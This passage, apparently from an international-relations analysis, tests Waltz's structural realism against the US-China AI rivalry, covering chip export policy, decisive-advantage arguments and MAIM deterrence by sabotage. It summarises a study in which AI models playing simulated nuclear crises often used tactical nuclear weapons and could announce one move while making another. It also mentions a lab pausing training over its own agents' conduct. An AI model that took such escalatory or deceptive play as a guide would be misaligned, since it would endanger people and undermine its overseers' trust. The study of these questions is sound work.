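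Armed forces are a better test because they don't compete for customers. *Algorithmic Bipolarity* (Şahin, 2026) finds that the American and Chinese armed forces want much the same things from AI: data combined from many sources, faster links between sensors and weapons, autonomous systems and quicker command. Waltz's theory would predict this convergence.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) judges that China does not yet appear bent on a race to superintelligence. In the United States, by contrast, a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project in 2024 to acquire AGI. If relative capability alone determined what states do, China should be the more alarmed, because it is behind. Beijing may be hiding its plans or may lack the chips to pursue them, but it may also think that superintelligence is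 unlikely or far away. That last explanation depends on a belief, so it belongs at the unit level.

Ideology also explains part of what China does. Chinese regulations require advanced AI systems to "uphold core socialist values", and Drexel reports that Beijing invests tens of billions of dollars a year in technology that serves the party's priorities. A ruling party worried about dissent would want to control chatbots even if no other country had them.

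### Middle powers

Waltz thought that secondary states, if free to choose, join the weaker side because the stronger side threatens them. The United States has far more compute than China, so his theory implies that middle powers will lean towards China or combine with each other.

Most of the projects in CNAS's index of sovereign AI do neither. About half of the infrastructure and model projects have an American partner. Both coalitions that Yurieva describes have a superpower at the centre. Middle powers are hedging by training their own models, but they run them mostly on American chips.

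This looks like bandwagoning if the AI world has one pole. It is less of a problem for Waltz's theory if there are two, because he thought the smaller allies of two superpowers have little effect on the balance of power. He could also say that a government that needs advanced chips is not free to choose, since China cannot supply enough of them.

Other theories explain the same choices without that condition. Stephen Walt argued in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) that states balance against threats, which depend not only on another state's power but also on how near it is, what weapons it has and how aggressive it seems. Japan has far less AI compute than the United States but is much closer to China, with which it has a territorial dispute, so Walt would expect it to stay allied with the United States. This explanation needs a judgement about intentions, which Waltz left out of his definition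 of structure.

Price may explain more in poorer countries. Drexel credits China with advantages in the Global South because its products are cheap and it shares some conditions with developing countries. A ministry that buys a Chinese system for its lower price is not doing so to balance against another state.

The timing of events also suggests that governments reacted more to what Washington did with its lead than to the lead's size, though Washington could not have done it without a lead. The American share of newly supplied compute rose in 2025 and again in early 2026, but the talk of an American "kill switch" followed the decision in June 2026 to withdraw Fable 5 from foreigners.

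### The United States

American leaders talk as if they had an equal rival. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A state that saw itself as the only pole would have less reason to hurry.

American policy on chips has been less consistent. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales to China of the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia had made to comply with earlier rules. In July it said it would allow the sales again, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked this to the deal on rare-earth magnets. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the much more powerful H200, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government. By November 2026 his administration had tightened the rules on renting chips to Chinese companies.

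The distribution of compute cannot explain these changes of direction, because the American share of new supply rose throughout. Chinese control of rare earths explains one of them, and Nvidia's interest in selling to China probably contributed to two. Even people who agree about the structure can draw opposite conclusions from it. Officials defended the H20 sales as a way to keep China dependent on American technology, while critics wanted to deny China the chips because of the same rivalry.

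The dispute with Anthropic fits Waltz's expectations worse. A government that feared a rival should want every capable lab available to it, but the Trump administration ordered federal agencies to stop using the products of one of the best. The reasons were domestic. The administration and Anthropic disagreed over who sets the limits on military use, and, according to the district court, the administration was punishing the company for criticism.

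### Stability with two poles

Waltz called a system stable if it stays anarchic and the number of great powers does not change in any way that matters. Two years is too short to test either condition. He also expected fewer wars between two poles, and the trade war of 2025 fits his picture of rivals who overreact and then step back. Washington and Beijing went from new restrictions to a deal in about two months. But both have nuclear weapons and lose money when trade stops, so they had reasons for caution unrelated to AI.

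Waltz's argument for stability also depends on each pole being able to judge the other's strength, which is unusually difficult with AI. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Each side could therefore enter a war thinking it had a good chance of winning. A secret cyberattack could make this worse, because a government might not know that a rival had already got into its systems. AI could bring back the uncertainty that Waltz associated with several poles, even when there are only two.

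### What states want

The rival explanations all refer to something Waltz excluded, such as beliefs, intentions or domestic quarrels. Donnelly argues more generally that supposedly structural explanations usually rely on how structure interacts with states' preferences, and that anarchy alone implies much less about behaviour than realists often suggest.

How a state responds to a given distribution of AI capability depends on its aims. A state with a tenth of the leader's compute may be content to buy the leader's AI, as many countries buy foreign medicines, if it mainly wants to be rich. If it wants to rule a neighbour that the leader protects, it has to overcome the gap.

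Waltz did assume one preference, that every state wants at least to survive. Because all states share it, he could still attribute differences in their conduct to their positions. The assumption explains why a government might pay more for domestic chips than a company would. But a state can usually pursue survival through more than one policy. Canada survives next to the United States by cooperating with it, and China might survive an American lead in AI by balancing, buying what it needs or negotiating limits. To predict which it will choose, we have to know what else it wants and how much it trusts Washington.

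How others see a state's capabilities also depends on their relationship with that state. Alexander Wendt wrote in 1995 that 500 British nuclear weapons threatened the United States less than five North Korean ones. Likewise, the US government lets Nvidia sell its best chips to Japan but not to China.

Waltz defended his theory by saying that it explained international politics, not foreign policy. On this view, structure explains why great powers repeatedly balance, while other theories must explain how a particular government does so. This protects the theory from most of the evidence above, but it also means that a policymaker cannot use a count of AI poles to predict what Beijing or Washington will do next year.

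### Domestic institutions as a filter

Neoclassical realists try to fill this gap. Gideon Rose named the school in 1998 in a review of several books, including Zakaria's *From Wealth to Power* and Schweller's *Deadly Imbalances*. Its members accept that a state's position sets broad limits on its foreign policy, but add that leaders have to perceive the pressure this position creates and that domestic institutions affect how they can respond.

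Şahin applies this to military AI. She defines algorithmic bipolarity as a distribution of power in which data production, algorithmic innovation and computing capacity are concentrated around two centres. Competition pushes both towards similar military goals, but their domestic institutions lead them to organise the work differently. The American armed forces assemble capabilities from companies, universities and agencies, which she calls network-based AI governance. China relies on central planning and the integration of civilian and military development, which she calls state-centred AI governance.

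The two models also attract other countries through technical standards, data rules, infrastructure and the need for compatible equipment. A state that builds its defence systems around one of them will find it hard to switch. Şahin treats the ability to shape other states' choices as part of what makes the two centres decisive, which goes beyond counting capabilities. Her view is closer to Strange's structural power than to Waltz's structure, and it allows her to call the system bipolar even though China has only about a tenth of the world's compute.

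Her framework accounts for both the differences between the American and Chinese programmes, which are hard to explain with a purely structural theory, and their similarities, which are hard to explain with a purely domestic one. But such a framework is easy to fit to any outcome, because the analyst can attribute similar behaviour to the international system and different behaviour to domestic institutions.

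To test whether institutions change how states respond to the distribution of AI capability, an analyst would have to say beforehand which institution changes which response. For example, American military AI should be vulnerable to disputes with suppliers because it relies on private companies, while central planning should expose Chinese military AI to planners' mistakes. The clash between the Pentagon and Anthropic supports the first prediction. The second is harder to check, since a Chinese ministry would probably not publicise its errors.

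### A simulated nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) claims to have experimental evidence that what an actor is willing to do can matter more than what it has. He ran 21 games in which two AI players each led a fictional nuclear power in a crisis. The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and each played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once.

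Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. Their options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and a nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 percent chance of escalating further by accident. Only the side whose action escalated knew it was an accident. A side won outright when it gained enough territory. Nine games were open-ended, with a maximum of 40 turns, and 12 had a deadline in the scenario.

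In Payne's games between AI models, GPT-5.2 had 57 percent of the two sides' nuclear capability, yet it lost all four of its games without a deadline. It announced restraint and practiced it, and its opponents learned that they could safely escalate. When a deadline meant that restraint would bring defeat, it became far more aggressive and won six of eight games. Payne concludes that capability brings no strategic benefit without a credible willingness to use it, and he presents this as a challenge to Waltz and Mearsheimer.

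The game's rules produce part of this result. Territory moves towards the side that escalates further, in proportion to the difference between the two actions. A cautious player therefore tends to lose regardless of its nuclear arsenal. In a real crisis, the side that escalates may instead unite its opponents or destroy what it wanted to win.

The 57 percent figure cannot be a simple share of starting warheads, because one state starts with 1,944 and the other with 347, which would give the side with more warheads 85 percent. The figure also leaves out conventional forces, in which the state with fewer warheads was stronger. Waltz would have counted conventional forces too, and he did not expect the stronger side to win every dispute.

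Four games are a small sample, since a player with an even chance in each would lose all four about one time in 16. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenarios, because the deadlines came with different scenarios.

Even a much larger tournament would be weak evidence of how states behave. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, while no government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. None of the models chose any of the eight options for making concessions, although governments often make them. A model has no population to protect and no generals or allies who might object. It also begins each game afresh, whereas Waltz's theory relies on states learning over decades which practices succeed. Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's caution came from its training, in which people rated its answers.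 If so, the results are evidence about how companies train models, and they might not hold for the next version of the same model.

### When a small lead could be decisive

Under the expectations tested so far, a slightly larger share of capability brings slightly more power. Some writers on AI think this relation has a threshold. *Demonstrating Restraint*, a 2026 paper, defines a decisive strategic advantage as a position in which a state can get its way through every kind of power and keep that position permanently. The argument that a small lead could produce such an advantage has four premises.

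AI first has to take over much of the work of AI research, so that better models lead to still better ones at increasing speed. Rendall and colleagues think the use of coding agents in AI engineering may be an early stage of this. Drexel replies that even many optimistic researchers increasingly doubt that AI will take off in this way.

The acceleration must then turn a short lead into a wide gap. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, published in 2025, quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner's view that mere months could separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. If capability doubles every *T* months and the follower is *L* months behind on the same path, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(*L*/*T*). A seven-month lead gives a factor of 1.5 if capability doubles once a year, but 128 if it doubles every month. But espionage could shorten the lead, and the factor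 would shrink again once progress slowed.

The leader would also have to use the gap before it closed. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) suggests that a state could turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one, for instance in cyberspace. Against a nuclear power, the state would need to do more, such as find every missile submarine or build a perfect missile defence. According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome countermeasures to such efforts. New weapons also still have to go through procurement and production. The experts in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) disagree about whether AGI would upset the nuclear balance or mainly give more actors destructive capabilities.

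Finally, the leader has to keep its position. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, suggest that it could secure scarce minerals and sites for power generation, file patents on an unprecedented scale and shape international rules while it still has the influence. Physical control of resources might last, but a rival great power could ignore the patents and rules, since under anarchy no court can make it comply.

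The argument holds only if all four premises do. If each had a 70 percent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the argument would have a 24 percent chance of being right, which a government could hardly ignore.

If the argument is right, measures such as the effective number of units are misleading close to the threshold. A state with 72 percent of the world's compute might be just short of being able to disarm its rivals or just past that point, and its share of compute would not show which. States might also react before anyone reaches the threshold. *Demonstrating Restraint* notes that foreign governments could fear for their countries' survival, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think that China might try to stop the United States by force if it saw an overwhelming American advantage coming.

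### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that this fear could keep the peace. They called the result mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They start from the premise that a rival's superintelligence threatens every other state, because the rival could either use it to dominate them or lose control of it. They argue that other states would detect such a project before it succeeded and could stop it by covertly spoiling training runs, by cyberattacks or, as a last resort, by physical attacks on data centres. They conclude that no state would make an open bid for superintelligence, because each would know that the others were willing to stop it.

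Several critics doubt that states would detect a rival's project in time. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that deterrence requires reliable knowledge of a rival's progress, which is harder to get than the proposal implies. The difficulty of verifying what a data centre is computing matters here because the decisive advance might be an algorithm rather than a new facility.

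States would also need to agree on what justifies sabotage. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, points out that mutual assured destruction has a clear red line, a nuclear attack. AI improves in many small steps, so a government might never find one that justifies risking war. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also finds the red lines unclear, as well as impossible to monitor, and adds that sabotage may not be able to stop AI progress.

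An essay by a RAND researcher, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, goes further in calling the basic threat not credible, because neither country could carry it out without using nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless activity. They allow that one might if the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself, noting that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

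Two states facing the same distribution of chips may act differently because their beliefs differ. Suppose a state would lose *D* if its rival gained a decisive advantage, and thinks this will happen with probability *q* if it does nothing. It expects sabotage to prevent this with probability *s*, but would lose *C* by attempting it, including from any retaliation. Sabotage is worthwhile if *s* × *q* × *D* > *C*. If *D* is 100, *C* is 30 and *s* is 0.5, the state should act only if *q* is above 0.6. A government that puts *q* at 0.2 would do nothing, and one that puts it at 0.8 would attack. If *s* is only 0.25 and the losses are the same, no value of *q* can make a threat of sabotage credible, because *q* would have to exceed 1.

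The regime could also become more dangerous over time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that better surveillance and security could make covert sabotage and cyberattacks ineffective, leaving states with only missiles to threaten each other.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into an insurmountable advantage. They argue that threats of sabotage are likely in any case, so the task is to add measures that make them stabilising. This fairly answers anyone who assumes that the alternative to deterrence is an undisturbed race, but it does not make a weak threat credible. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, treats the whole idea as an example of the hype about military AI.

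Neither the United States nor China is known to have threatened the other's data centres, and OpenAI paused its training in 2026 because of what its own agents had done. Supporters of the theory of deterrence by sabotage could answer that superintelligence is not yet close enough for states to make such threats. That may be true, but it means the theory still rests mainly on reasoning rather than on what states have done.

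Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend nearly the opposite, that the United States make its AI industry more resilient so that rivals gain less from attacking it. During the Cold War, each side protected its missiles and left its cities exposed, which made a first strike pointless. Under MAIM, the AI projects must remain exposed. Resilient data centres would remove a temptation to attack, but would also leave a weaker state unable to stop a leader it believed was about to pull decisively ahead.
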